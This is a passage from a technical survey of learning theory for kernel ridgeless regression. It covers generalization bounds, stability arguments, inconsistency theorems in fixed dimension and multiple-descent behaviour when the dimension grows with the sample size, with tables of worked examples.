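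Koehler and colleagues explain why Bartlett and Long's theorem does not contradict theirs. Bartlett and Long's theorem rules out bounds that limit the excess risk, instead of the gap between test and training error, and that do not use the training error or the noise level. The new bound also uses T_k, which describes the input distribution, and its Gaussian assumption excludes problems with a finite list of possible inputs.

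### Allowing some training error

Numerical rounding, early stopping or a small ridge all leave some training error. Zhou, Koehler and colleagues (2021), in *Optimistic Rates*, cover these cases with one inequality that holds for all functions in the RKHS at once. Apart from smaller terms,

total error ≤ (1 + β)(√(training error) + ‖f‖√(T_k/n))²,

with β = 32(√(log(1/δ)/n) + √(k/n)), which must be at most one. The name refers to bounds that improve when the training error is small. An earlier bound of this type, by Srebro and colleagues, had a leading factor of 200,000 log³ n, far too large for noisy interpolation.

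The proof uses the fact that, for a function chosen independently of the sample, the root mean square of the training residuals is close to the square root of the total error. A function fitted to the sample can have smaller residuals. For Gaussian features, Gordon's comparison inequality limits the reduction in their root mean square to about ‖f‖√(T_k/n) by replacing the random feature matrix with two random vectors.

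The table applies the inequality to the running example, with k = 1 and normal features instead of random signs. It leaves out β and the smaller terms.

| λ | Training error | Squared norm of the fit | Main term of the bound | True total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 1.0 | 0.32 | 0.262 |
| 0.01 | 0.062 | 7.2 | 0.27 | 0.253 |
| 0.001 | 0.0020 | 21 | 0.26 | 0.255 |
| 0 | 0 | 26 | 0.26 | 0.255 |

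As λ falls, the training error goes to zero and the squared norm rises to 26, but their combined effect hardly changes. Zhou and colleagues prove that, under the conditions for benign overfitting, the total error tends to σ² throughout the part of the ridge path where the fit's norm is at least as large as the target's. They found the same flat curve in a simulation with 600 samples and 12,000 small eigenvalues.

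The table is only an illustration, because 100 samples are too few for a guarantee. At 95 per cent confidence and k = 1, the condition β ≤ 1 requires about 7,600 samples. The earlier theorem for interpolating functions requires at least 32,500 if its constant is 66.

The inequality is also accurate when overfitting is not benign, but only with a more careful limit on how far a function can reduce its residuals. For p = 2n features of equal variance, with r² = 1 and σ² = 0.25, the main term without this more careful limit is 1.5. The true total error is 1, and predicting zero gives 1.25. With a limit suited to equal variances, Zhou and colleagues recover the exact large-sample error of the ridgeless fit on both sides of p = n. The remaining error in their bound shrinks only like n^(−1/4). For least squares with p below n, they show that no uniform argument based on the training error alone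 can improve this rate, although the actual fluctuations are of order n^(−1/2).

The general inequality is finite but very loose for eigenvalues that follow a power law. Suppose the features are Gaussian and μ_k = 1/k². The effective ridge formula gives a squared norm of about σ²/κ, or 0.41σ²n², for the fit to the noise. The condition β ≤ 1 keeps k below n/1024, so T_k is at least about 1024/n. The bound on the total error is then about 830σ² at best, while the true error tends to 2σ².

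Both papers prove their results only for Gaussian features, so the results do not cover common kernels. Koehler and colleagues know of no reason why a similar inequality should fail for other data, but they leave this as an open question.

### Stability without a ridge

Bousquet and Elisseeff's stability bound for ridge regression is proportional to 1/(nλ). Rangamani, Rosasco and Poggio (2020), in *For interpolating kernel machines, minimizing the norm of the ERM solution minimizes stability*, replace the worst-case change in loss with an average one. Their leave-one-out stability is the average increase in the loss at a training point when one removes that point and refits. They show that this average bounds from above the expected excess risk of the fit to the remaining n − 1 points.

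An interpolating fit has no loss at its own training points. Its leave-one-out stability is therefore exactly the expected total error of a fit to n − 1 samples, noise included. Even when this stability is calculated perfectly, the resulting bound on the excess risk is at least σ². In the example the bound would be about 0.255, which is about fifty times the true excess risk, though not vacuous.

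Rangamani and colleagues do not calculate the stability exactly. They bound it through the condition number of K, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue s_max to its smallest, s_min. The main part of their bound is a constant times the average of

(√s_max/s_min)(s_max/s_min)²‖y‖².

This expression is finite for a fixed invertible K, but it grows with n for every kernel with bounded K(x, x). The smallest eigenvalue is at most the average of K(x_i, x_i), and ‖y‖² is n times the mean squared label, so the expression is at least of order n. In the example it is about 24 million. A separate version for linear regression instead contains ‖y‖²/s_min, which is about 154 and also grows at least in proportion to n.

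Rangamani and colleagues prove that the interpolating fit with the smallest norm minimises their bound, and conclude that it has the smallest test error. The conclusion does not follow, because a fit with a higher upper bound can have a lower error. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro calculate the lowest error any interpolating function can reach with Gaussian features when it is chosen with knowledge of the target and the feature covariance. The best such function has an average excess risk of σ²n/(p − 1 − n), or 0.0025 in the example, half that of the smallest-norm fit. The simulation by Rangamani and colleagues, with 200 samples in 1,000 dimensions, shows the error rising as the fit moves away from the smallest-norm solution, but its labels contain no noise.

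Katende (2026), in *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems*, argues that benign overfitting can occur without stability. Katende follows two training runs whose samples differ in one example. If D_t is the distance between the two predictors after step t, the analysis looks for numbers a_t and b_t with

D_{t+1} ≤ a_t D_t + b_t.

Combining these inequalities over all steps gives an upper limit on the final distance, called a certificate. A small certificate guarantees a small gap between training and test error. Katende states a theorem that in some cases of benign overfitting no such certificate is small. The proof sketch relies on directions that the training data constrain only weakly.

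A more direct argument gives the same conclusion for any method that interpolates noisy labels. If one label changes from y_i to y_i′ and the model is refitted, its prediction at x_i changes from y_i to y_i′. The squared loss at the original point (x_i, y_i) therefore rises from 0 to (y_i − y_i′)², and a stability bound that holds at every point must be at least this large. In the example, reversing the noise in one label moves the prediction at that input by 1, but at a typical new input by only about 0.014. Worst-case stability therefore measures a much larger change than the one that affects test error.

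Katende's experiments do not test the theorem, because their main fits did not interpolate. With 256 samples, 512 features and a noise variance of 0.0625, gradient descent ended with a training error of about 0.065. Increasing the step size eightfold raised the certificate by the same factor, from 0.0056 to 0.045, but the test error stayed at 0.060.

### Following the fit during training

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel*, combine stability with Rademacher complexity. Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. For the ridgeless kernel fit, the main term of their bound on the gap between test and training loss remains finite. It is at most

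(1/n) √K_max √(yᵀK⁻¹y) ‖y‖,

where K_max is an upper limit on K(x_i, x_i) and the loss is half the squared error.

With label noise, this expression cannot become small. The average of yᵀK⁻¹y is at least σ²n/K_max, so the expression is at least about σ times the root mean square label. Doubling it to convert to squared error gives a bound of at least 2σ² on the total error, or at least σ² on the excess risk. The bound can be lower than the error of predicting zero only if the signal has more than three times the variance of the noise. In the running example the signal has four times the variance of the noise, but the doubled term is 1.6, still above the error of 1.25 from predicting zero. Chen and colleagues describe the kernel bound as being of constant order, and contrast it with a smaller bound for networks that learn features.

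The full bound also contains a remainder that depends on the training time t. For a convex loss without a ridge, this remainder is of order √(t/n) at long training times. Gradient flow multiplies the training residual along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue s by exp(−st/n), so reducing every component to 1 per cent of its initial size takes about 4.6n/s_min. By then the remainder is at least of constant order, and it goes to infinity as the fit approaches exact interpolation.

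## For which kernels does ridgeless regression fail when the input dimension is fixed?

When the input dimension is fixed and the labels are noisy, an excess risk bound that stays at the level of the noise is often correct for common kernels. Each noisy label distorts the fit over a region with volume of order 1/n, where n is the number of samples. There are n such regions, so their total volume does not shrink as n grows, and neither does the excess risk.

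### The Laplace kernel at every width

The problem is easiest to see in one dimension with the Laplace kernel exp(−|x − x′|/h), whose squared RKHS norm is proportional to ∫f² + h²∫(f′)². Between two neighbouring inputs, the ridgeless fit therefore solves f = h²f″ and depends only on their two labels. If the inputs are evenly spaced and the target varies slowly compared with the spacing, the excess risk has an exact formula. The table gives its values, where r² is the mean square of the target.

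| Width h divided by the spacing | Bias divided by r² | Variance divided by σ² | Excess risk for r² = 1, σ² = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | below 0.00001 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.73 |

With a wide kernel, the fit nearly joins neighbouring labels with straight lines, which leaves two-thirds of the noise variance, as in Tsigler and Bartlett's weighted cosine fit. With a narrow kernel, the fit falls back towards zero between inputs, which removes noise but also removes the target. No width makes both the error from noise and the error in recovering the target small. More data does not help, because these errors depend only on the ratio of the kernel width to the spacing between inputs.

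In *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon*, Rakhlin and Zhai (2018) proved that ridgeless regression with the Laplace kernel is inconsistent for random inputs in any fixed odd dimension d. They assume that the inputs lie in the unit ball with a density between two positive constants, that the target is smooth and not identically zero, and that the noise is +1 or −1 with equal probability. With probability at least 1 − O(1/√n), the excess risk exceeds a positive constant for all kernel widths h simultaneously, so choosing h from the data cannot make the method consistent.

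The proof treats wide and narrow kernels separately. In odd dimensions the squared norm is a weighted sum of squared derivatives up to order (d + 1)/2, so for wide kernels a bound on the norm limits how quickly the fit can change. The fit misses the target by exactly 1, the size of the noise, at every training input. Most inputs are about n^(−1/d) from their nearest neighbour, and the fit cannot return to the target within a small fraction of that distance, so the error persists over a ball of volume about 1/n around most inputs. For narrow kernels, with width h far below n^(−1/d), the squared norm of the fit f is nearly the integral of f². Rakhlin and Zhai show that the fit then has at most two-thirds of the target's squared size, so its error is at least a fixed fraction of the target's size.

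### Sobolev spaces and evenly spaced inputs

A Sobolev space of order s contains the functions whose derivatives up to order s are square-integrable. *Kernel interpolation in Sobolev spaces is not consistent in low dimensions* (Buchholz, 2022) extends the result to kernels whose RKHS is such a space, in every fixed dimension d, when d/2 < s < 3d/4. The kernel eigenvalues μ_k of these spaces fall like k^(−2s/d), so the theorem covers decay exponents 2s/d between 1 and 1.5. The Laplace kernel has s = (d + 1)/2, which is below 3d/4 only when d ≥ 3. The proof uses sharp bounds on the eigenvalues of random kernel matrices.

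Beaglehole, Belkin and Pandit (2022), in *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions*, placed the inputs on an evenly spaced grid. They proved that ridgeless regression is inconsistent for translation-invariant kernels, which depend only on x − x′, under mild conditions on the kernel's spectrum. The result holds for any nonzero target and any kernel width, including one chosen from the data.

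On a grid the spread of noise has a simple description. With n evenly spaced inputs on a circle, waves whose frequencies differ by a multiple of n take the same values at every input. The data cannot distinguish them, so the ridgeless fit divides the observed amplitude among them in proportion to their eigenvalues. If q_1, q_2, … are the shares within one such group, noise contributes (σ²/n) Σ q_j² to the excess risk. There are n groups, so

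variance = σ² × (average of Σ q_j² over the groups).

The variance is small only if most groups spread their amplitude over many waves. Changing the kernel's width stretches its spectrum but keeps the shape, so a width that achieves this also spreads out the low frequencies, where a smooth target lies. The formula also implies that the variance never exceeds σ² on a grid, because the shares in each group sum to one, but this bound need not hold for random inputs.

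### A lower bound for more kernels

These theorems leave out neural tangent kernels. Li, Zhang and Lin (2023), in *Kernel interpolation generalizes poorly*, proved a slightly weaker bound that includes them when the inputs are uniform on a sphere. Their four assumptions are:

- The eigenvalues μ_k are of order k^(−β) for some β > 1.
- The sum Σ_k μ_k^α φ_k(x)² is bounded over all inputs x for every α above 1/β. Uniformly bounded component functions satisfy this, and so do Sobolev spaces on smooth domains.
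- The kernel is Hölder continuous, a mild condition on how fast it can change.
- The noise variance is at least σ² at every input.

For any ε > 0 and δ > 0, if n is large enough, the excess risk averaged over the noise is then at least cσ²n^(−ε) with probability at least 1 − δ. With ε = 0.1, going from a thousand samples to a million only halves this lower bound. Li and colleagues point out that the theorem does not prove inconsistency, because the required n depends on ε. An error that falls like 1/log n would satisfy the theorem and still go to zero.

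The proof uses the integral-operator method, which gave no upper bound at zero ridge. A lower bound is easier. The variance can only rise as λ falls, so the variance at any positive ridge is a lower bound on the ridgeless variance. Li and colleagues show that the variance is of order σ²λ^(−1/β)/n for λ down to n^(−β), up to an arbitrarily small power of n. At the smallest such λ, the variance is almost constant in n. Earlier versions of the approximation needed λ of at least order n^(−1/2), where the variance still goes to zero.

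Yang (2025), in *Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation*, removed the continuity assumption and measured the error in norms between the mean square and the RKHS norm. These norms replace Σ θ_k² with Σ θ_k²/μ_k^t for some t between 0 and 1, which gives rough errors more weight. Under Li and colleagues' second assumption, the squared error in these norms grows at least like n^(tβ), up to an arbitrarily small power of n. The ridgeless fit therefore estimates a function's derivatives poorly even where its estimates of the function's values are tolerable.

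### Harmful overfitting without a kernel

*Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026) proves a constant lower bound with a geometric argument that does not use a kernel matrix. The norm adds up the sizes of all derivatives up to order k, each measured by the integral of its p-th power, for any p ≥ 1. The theorem again assumes that the input density lies between two positive constants, and also that noise is present everywhere and the best possible predictor belongs to the space. It requires d/p < k < 1.5d/p, which for p = 2 is Buchholz's range.

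The argument has three steps. First, Karhadkar and colleagues build an interpolating function from separate bumps, one at each input, whose norm is an upper bound on that of the smallest-norm interpolant. Second, they show that a fixed fraction of the inputs have badly wrong labels and lie at least a constant times n^(−1/d) from every other input. Third, a Sobolev inequality limits how much a function can change over a short distance, given how much of its norm comes from that region. The bound on the total norm therefore prevents the fit from returning quickly to accurate values around most of these inputs, so their neighbourhoods together contribute a constant error.

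The upper limit on k is related to pairs of inputs that are very close together. Bumps narrow enough to separate such a pair have large norms, and when k ≥ 1.5d/p, these rare pairs make the variance of the total infinite.

The result applies to every interpolating function whose norm is within a factor c of the smallest, not just to the ridgeless fit. The lower bound on the error is proportional to c^(−pd/(kp−d)). With k = 2 derivatives, d = 3 dimensions and p = 2, doubling the allowed norm lowers the bound by a factor of 64. An interpolating function can therefore avoid this bound only if its norm is much larger than the smallest possible.

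### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

An inconsistent fit can still be useful if its error levels off at a small value. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, therefore divided inconsistent methods into two classes. For regression, their three classes depend on the limit of the expected excess risk as n grows:

- benign: the limit is zero;
- tempered: the limit is positive and finite;
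- catastrophic: the limit is infinite.

They applied the effective-ridge formula to kernel regression. At zero ridge, it reproduces the narrow condition for benign overfitting that Bartlett and colleagues found for a fixed kernel. Eigenvalues that decay as a power law give tempered overfitting, with the limit already derived. Eigenvalues that fall at least as fast as k^(−log k) give catastrophic overfitting. A positive ridge makes all of these fits benign, but their ridge parameter equals nλ in our notation, so holding it fixed means that λ shrinks like 1/n.

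For inputs on a d-dimensional surface, Laplace kernels have eigenvalues of order k^(−(d+1)/d), so the formula gives a limit of σ²/d. Neural tangent kernels of ReLU networks have the same decay on a sphere. Gaussian kernels have eigenvalues that fall roughly like exp(−k^(2/d)), so they are in the catastrophic class. Mallinar and colleagues tested these predictions on spheres with pure-noise labels. The error levelled off for the ridgeless Laplace fit and grew for the ridgeless Gaussian fit, and adding a small ridge made the Gaussian fit benign.

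The formula treats the component functions as independent Gaussian variables, and Mallinar and colleagues describe its derivation as non-rigorous. In one dimension, it predicts a limit of σ² for the Laplace kernel, while the exact limit for a fixed width is two-thirds of σ². The formula therefore puts the kernel in the correct class but overestimates the limit by 50%.

### Condition numbers and eigenvalue decay

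In *Characterizing Overfitting in Kernel Ridgeless Regression Through the Eigenspectrum*, Cheng and colleagues aim to prove the tempered and catastrophic cases without Gaussian features. They assume p independent sub-Gaussian components, where p is at least a large enough multiple of n. Their main tool is a bound on the condition number of the kernel matrix, which replaces the eigenvalue condition Tsigler and Bartlett assumed.

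The largest eigenvalue of K is of order nμ_1 for both kinds of decay. To see what limits the smallest, choose a unit vector orthogonal to the first n − 1 component vectors. Only the remaining components contribute to K along this direction, and on average they contribute Σ_{j≥n} μ_j. For polynomial decay this sum is of order nμ_n, because many terms have similar size. For exponential decay it is only of order μ_n, because the first few terms dominate. The results match this estimate:

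| Eigenvalue decay | Condition number of K | Ridgeless excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | at most of order μ_1/μ_n | between two positive constants |
| Exponential | of order nμ_1/μ_n | at least a constant times n |

The condition number result for exponential decay assumes Gaussian features and p equal to a fixed multiple of n, which is narrower than the main theorem's sub-Gaussian assumption. The effective-ridge formula gives the same growth. For μ_k = exp(−ak) with small a, the variance is about anσ², or about 100σ² when a = 0.1 and n = 1000.

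The upper bound for polynomial decay also follows from Barzilai and Shamir's theorem. Cheng and colleagues add a lower bound and a failure probability that falls exponentially.

They then drop the assumption that the features are independent. The smallest eigenvalue of K is now at least Pnμ_n, where P is a random factor that may go to zero as n grows. In their simulations with sine and cosine features, the smallest eigenvalue fell much faster than with independent features. It also fell much faster for the Laplace kernel with normally distributed one-dimensional inputs, but the test error stayed bounded. A well-behaved smallest eigenvalue is therefore sufficient for tempered overfitting but not necessary.

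### Strong and weak ridges

*A Comprehensive Analysis on the Learning Curve in Kernel Ridge Regression*, by Cheng and colleagues, shows how large the ridge must be for dependence between features to stop mattering. They assume that the kernel eigenvalues μ_k fall like k^(−1−a), that the ridge λ falls like n^(−b), and that there are more features than samples. They call the ridge strong if b ≤ 1 + a, so that λ is at least of order μ_n, and weak if it is smaller or zero. Their dependent case includes inner-product kernels on spheres, kernels with bounded component functions and many translation-invariant kernels.

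| Features | Variance with a strong ridge | Variance with a weak or zero ridge |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | of order σ²n^(−1+b/(1+a)) | of order σ² |
| Dependent | at most of order σ²n^(−1+b/(1+a)) | at most of order σ²n^(2a), up to logarithms |

With a = 1 and λ = 1/n, for example, the variance falls at least as fast as 1/√n for both kinds of features. The bias bounds also agree when the ridge is strong. The rates agree because a strong ridge keeps the eigenvalues of K_{>k} + nλI within a constant factor of one another, however irregular K_{>k} is. Barzilai and Shamir had already proved the variance bound for dependent features with a weak ridge.

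In Cheng and colleagues' simulations with strong ridges, sine features of a single input, independent Gaussian features and independent random signs all gave the same learning curves. These simulations used eigenvalues of order k^(−2), 2,000 features and 100 to 1,000 samples. At zero ridge on the unit disc, the Laplace kernel's variance stayed bounded as n grew, while that of a neural tangent kernel with one hidden layer kept growing. Cheng and colleagues leave the cause of this difference open. No single rate can therefore describe all dependent features at zero ridge, although the bound n^(2a) may be far from sharp.

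Near-duplicate inputs are one possible cause of failure. Among a thousand random inputs on the interval from 0 to 1, the average gap is 0.001, but the closest pair is typically 0.0000007 apart. The labels of that pair still differ by about the size of the noise. If the kernel's eigenvalues fall like k^(−2), the fit joins the two labels with a steep line that ends at the second input, so the error this adds is confined to the tiny gap between them. If the eigenvalues fall like k^(−4), the fit is close to a cubic spline, whose slope cannot change abruptly, so it overshoots on both sides of the pair before turning back.

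If the two closest inputs are separated by a typical minimum gap and the others are evenly spaced, that pair alone adds about 0.13nσ² to the cubic fit's variance, or 130σ² at a thousand samples. For independent features with the same eigenvalues, the formula gives a limit of 3σ². Polynomial eigenvalue decay therefore does not guarantee tempered overfitting for actual kernels.

The same mechanism may operate in the experiment on the disc. The neural tangent kernel there is a function of the inner product of two inputs and is infinitely smooth inside the disc, whereas the Laplace kernel has a kink wherever two inputs coincide. On a sphere, the neural tangent kernel also has a kink where two inputs coincide. The experiment therefore does not refute Mallinar and colleagues' claim that this kernel is tempered on spheres. The polynomial decay that Cheng and colleagues cite for it was also a result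 about spheres.

### What this means for results that assume Gaussian features

Formulas derived for Gaussian features give the correct upper rates when λ is at least of order μ_n. Below that level, the predicted rates can be slightly too high, as for the Laplace kernel in one dimension, or far too low, as for the cubic spline. Cheng and colleagues show that the formulas can fail at zero ridge, but their conclusion that such results apply only when the ridge is strong goes further than this evidence. Misiakiewicz and Saeed proved the formulas at zero ridge for kernels with many small, similar eigenvalues. In fixed dimension, though, a ridgeless prediction based only on the eigenvalues needs a separate check for each kernel and input distribution.

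### Changing the bandwidth

Medvedev, Vardi and Srebro (2024), in *Overfitting Behaviour of Gaussian Kernel Ridgeless Regression*, find that ridgeless regression with the Gaussian kernel is not consistent in fixed dimension for any choice of bandwidth, even if the bandwidth shrinks as n grows, and that with enough noise it always does worse than predicting zero. Their analysis also relies on the Gaussian-feature formula.

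We can see why by applying that formula in one dimension, with the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/γ²), inputs uniform on a circle, and a slowly varying target with mean square r². If γ is 0.34 times the average spacing between inputs, the excess risk is 0.40r² + 0.59σ² for every large n. If γ is 0.90 times the spacing, the excess risk is 0.03r² + 3.0σ². Widening the kernel further makes the variance grow without limit, while a much narrower kernel predicts almost zero everywhere. When σ² exceeds about 1.8r², no bandwidth beats predicting zero. Tuning the bandwidth can therefore turn catastrophic overfitting into tempered overfitting, but not into benign overfitting.

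### Adding a narrow spike to the kernel

Changing the shape of the kernel works better. In *Mind the Spikes*, Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023) add a small, very narrow kernel, or spike, to an ordinary smooth one. If the spike has height ρ and is much narrower than the typical gap between inputs, it adds roughly ρI to the kernel matrix, as the tail of small eigenvalues does in self-induced regularisation. Away from the training inputs, the ridgeless fit is therefore close to ridge regression with the smooth kernel and λ = ρ/n.

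Haas and colleagues prove that such fits can reach the best possible rates in fixed dimension, even though they interpolate. The spikes add little to the excess risk. For a thousand inputs on [0, 1] and Laplace spikes of width one millionth, they add at most about 0.001σ² if the residuals are the size of the noise. The inconsistency theorems do not apply because the kernel changes shape with n and the fit has very large derivatives. Haas and colleagues also show that benign overfitting in fixed dimension requires large derivatives, and they obtain a similar effect in wide networks by adding small, rapid oscillations to the activation function.

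In practice someone still has to choose ρ, and the choice involves the same balance of bias and variance as choosing λ.

### Labels without noise

All these failures come from fitting noise. Without it, the excess risk equals the bias, and the ridgeless fit can converge quickly. Suppose that μ_k falls like k^(−α) and that the part of the target beyond component k, Σ_{j>k} θ_j², falls like k^(−q). In this notation, the results of Cheng and colleagues for dependent features at zero ridge are:

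| Smoothness of the target | Bias of the ridgeless fit |
|---|---|
| α < q ≤ 2α | of order n^(−q) |
| q > 2α | at most of order n^(−2α) |

A smoother target thus gives a faster rate until q reaches 2α, after which the kernel's smoothness limits the guarantee. The kernel min(x, x′) on the interval from 0 to 1 has α = 2, and its ridgeless fit joins the labels with straight lines. For a smooth target with the right behaviour at the ends of the interval, the error of each line is proportional to the square of the gap between neighbouring inputs, so the squared error is of order n^(−4), which matches the rate in the table.

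When q is below α, the target lies outside the RKHS and the guarantee is much weaker. The exponents in the summary table and in the theorem of Cheng and colleagues differ by a factor of two, and for α = 2 neither implies convergence. The true error can still go to zero. For example, when the target has a single jump, straight-line interpolation has a large error only in the gap containing the jump, so its squared error is of order 1/n.

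## Does ridgeless regression work better when the input dimension grows with the sample size?

With noisy labels, ridgeless regression fails in fixed dimension for many common kernels. If the input dimension d grows with the number of samples n, its excess risk can go to zero, though slowly and not at every sample size. Liang and Rakhlin gave an early explanation, prompted by experiments on handwritten digits.

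For each of the 45 pairs of MNIST digits, Liang and Rakhlin labelled one digit +1 and the other −1, and fitted a regression with the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/d) to about 10,000 images of d = 784 pixels. Zero ridge had a lower test error than ridges of 0.1 and 1 on all 45 pairs. A finer grid of eight positive values from 0.01 to 1.28 contained a better ridge for only one pair. The test favours zero ridge because digit labels contain very little noise, and because the grid has no values between zero and 0.01, where a small positive ridge might have done better.

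### How curvature adds to the diagonal

Their theorem assumes that n and d are of the same order. Each input is a vector of independent coordinates multiplied by the square root of a covariance matrix Σ, whose largest eigenvalue is at most one. The kernel is K(x, x′) = h(⟨x, x′⟩/d) for a smooth, nonlinear function h.

In high dimension, two independent inputs are nearly orthogonal, so ⟨x_i, x_j⟩/d is close to zero. Near zero, h is close to its tangent, h(0) + h′(0)⟨x_i, x_j⟩/d. On the diagonal, however, ‖x_i‖²/d is close to t = Tr(Σ)/d, the average variance of a coordinate. There h differs from its tangent by

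c = h(t) − h(0) − h′(0)t.

Apart from small corrections, the kernel matrix is therefore

K ≈ h(0)11ᵀ + h′(0)XXᵀ/d + cI,

where 11ᵀ is the matrix of ones. El Karoui had proved this approximation in 2010. If h is convex and curved, c is positive and acts like a ridge of c/n, a case of self-induced regularisation. For h(a) = exp(2a) and t = 0.5, c is 0.72. For a linear kernel it is zero.

Let s_j be the eigenvalues of XXᵀ/d, and let r = c/h′(0). For centred inputs, the bound has two main terms:

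variance ≤ (8σ²/d) Σ_j s_j/(r + s_j)²,

bias ≤ ‖f*‖² min_k [(1/n) Σ_{j>k} (j-th eigenvalue of K) + 2R²√(k/n)],

where R² is again an upper limit on K(x, x). No term in the variance sum exceeds 1/(4r), so curvature keeps the bound finite at zero ridge. The bias bound is small only if a few eigenvalues make up most of the trace of K, which requires the eigenvalues of Σ to decay. If they decay too fast, though, t and r become small and the variance bound grows.

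Liang and Rakhlin illustrate this balance with 500 samples in 100 dimensions. The bounds here omit σ², ‖f*‖² and constant factors. A fast decay gives r = 0.005, a variance bound of 14.3 and a bias bound of 0.08. A slower decay gives r = 0.25, a variance bound of 0.45 and a bias bound of 0.75. A still slower decay gives r = 0.75, a variance bound of 0.19 and a bias bound of 1.6.

The theorem explains how interpolation can succeed, but it does not guarantee the results on digits, because its remainder is of order log^4.1(d)/d even for bounded inputs. At d = 784 this expression is about 3, which is larger than the error of 1 from always predicting zero.

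The covariance eigenvalues must decay for ridgeless regression to work well in this setting. Liang and Rakhlin note that for normal inputs with equal variances, the estimator's variance stays large when the sample size n and the input dimension d are of the same order. Later work showed that this is the first of a series of peaks in the error, with much lower error between them.

### Eigenvalues in blocks

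Let n be of order d^γ for a fixed γ > 0, and let the inputs be uniform on the unit sphere in d dimensions. For a kernel that depends only on the inner product of two inputs, the components are spherical harmonics, which are polynomials. About d^k/k! of them have degree k, and these all share one eigenvalue of order d^(−k). The eigenvalues of each degree therefore have a roughly constant sum as d grows.

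On the unit sphere, the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2) equals exp(⟨x, x′⟩ − 1). For d = 100 its blocks are approximately:

| Degree | Number of components | Eigenvalue of each | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.0037 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 5,049 | 0.000036 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 171,600 | 0.00000036 | 0.06 |
| 4 and above | infinitely many | at most 0.0000000035 | 0.02 |

With 1,000 samples, γ is 1.5. The eigenvalues from degree 2 upwards sum to 0.26 and act like a ridge of about 0.00026. The ridgeless fit therefore keeps about 93 per cent of each linear coefficient and 12 per cent of each quadratic one. If d grows while γ stays at 1.5, the linear figure tends to 100 per cent and the quadratic figure to zero.

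*Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) proved that the limit on the degree applies to every kernel method whose kernel is unchanged by rotations. If n lies between d^m and d^(m+1), and is not too close to either, no such method can achieve a lower error than the best polynomial approximation of degree m. Kernel ridge regression achieves this error, to leading order, with a ridge that goes to zero. At γ = 2.5, for example, it can learn a quadratic target completely but cannot learn any of a cubic one.

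### Peaks at whole-number exponents

Liang, Rakhlin and Zhai (2019), in *On the Multiple Descent of Minimum-Norm Interpolants*, bounded the ridgeless variance for inputs with independent sub-Gaussian coordinates. For n between d^m and d^(m+1), it is at most a constant times

σ² (d^m/n + n/d^(m+1)).

The first term is the error from estimating about d^m coefficients. The second comes from fitting the noise using the next block, which has about d^(m+1) directions.

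Standard concentration bounds are again too coarse to give a positive lower bound on the small eigenvalues. Liang and colleagues instead use the fact that an average of squares cannot be small if a fixed share of the squares are not small. This gives a lower bound without requiring the sample average to be close to the true average.

The bound is lowest at n = d^(m+1/2), where it is of order d^(−1/2), or n^(−1/(2m+1)) in terms of the sample size. The guaranteed rate therefore slows as n becomes a higher power of d, from n^(−1/3) for m = 1 to n^(−1/11) for m = 5, and approaches the constant error of fixed dimension. When n is close to a whole power of d, the bound does not go to zero. In simulations with 5,000 samples and varying d, the variance peaked where the theory predicted.

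Two papers from 2022 then derived the error at these peaks: Misiakiewicz (2022), in *Spectrum of inner-product kernel matrices in the polynomial regime*, and Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Learning Curves and Higher-Order Scaling Limits for Dot Product Kernel Regression*. When n is of order d^m, the kernel matrix has three parts. The lower degrees contribute a few very large eigenvalues, the degrees above m contribute a multiple of the identity, and the eigenvalues from degree m itself follow the Marchenko–Pastur law. Writing b_m for the sum of the eigenvalues of degree m and b_{>m} for the sum over all higher degrees, the error depends on the kernel only through

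ζ = (nλ + b_{>m})/b_m.

The variance peak grows like 1/√ζ as ζ shrinks. ζ is still positive when the ridge is zero, so the peak is finite, unlike the peak of linear regression at p = n.

The part of the target above degree m acts as noise, as omitted features do in linear regression, and can cause a peak by itself. Both papers average over random high-degree coefficients of the target. Misiakiewicz leaves open the result for a single fixed target when m is 2 or more.

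The next table applies the effective-ridge formula to the Gaussian kernel above, with d = 100 and zero ridge.

| Samples | Variance divided by σ² |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 200 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 0.19 |
| 7,000 | 0.44 |
| 40,000 | 0.27 |

Going from 1,000 to 7,000 samples more than doubles the variance. The peaks occur at sample sizes somewhat larger than the block sizes of 100 and 5,049, because ζ is not small at zero ridge (about 0.7 and 0.4). As d grows, the variance in the valleys falls like 1/√d, but the peaks do not shrink.

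The kernel determines whether the peaks are visible. In simulations with convolutional kernels, Xiao and colleagues varied the ratio between the eigenvalues of successive blocks from 2 to 128. The error fell steadily as n grew when the ratio was small, but rose and fell several times when it was large.

### The error at every ridge

Results like that of Ghorbani and colleagues leave an additive error that goes to zero at an unspecified rate, so they cannot show whether ridgeless regression converges as fast as ridge regression with a well-chosen λ. In *The phase diagram of kernel interpolation in large dimensions*, Zhang, Lu and Lin found the rate for λ = 0 by proving upper and lower bounds of the same order. In 2026, Lu and colleagues proved matching bounds for λ = 0 and for every λ of order d^(−u), with u > 0 fixed.

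Both papers measure the smoothness of the target by a number s ≥ 0 for which Σ_k θ_k²/μ_k^s stays bounded as d grows. At s = 0 this bounds only the target's mean square, and at s = 1 it bounds the target's RKHS norm. For any s, it implies that the degree-k part of the target has a mean square of order at most d^(−ks). The lower bounds also require the target to reach this order in the blocks next to the highest degree that the fit learns.

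The population model to which Lu and colleagues compare kernel regression has noise of variance σ²/n in each coefficient and a ridge of

ρ = max(λ, 1/n).

Its error is

(σ²/n) Σ_k μ_k²/(μ_k + ρ)² + Σ_k ρ²θ_k²/(μ_k + ρ)².

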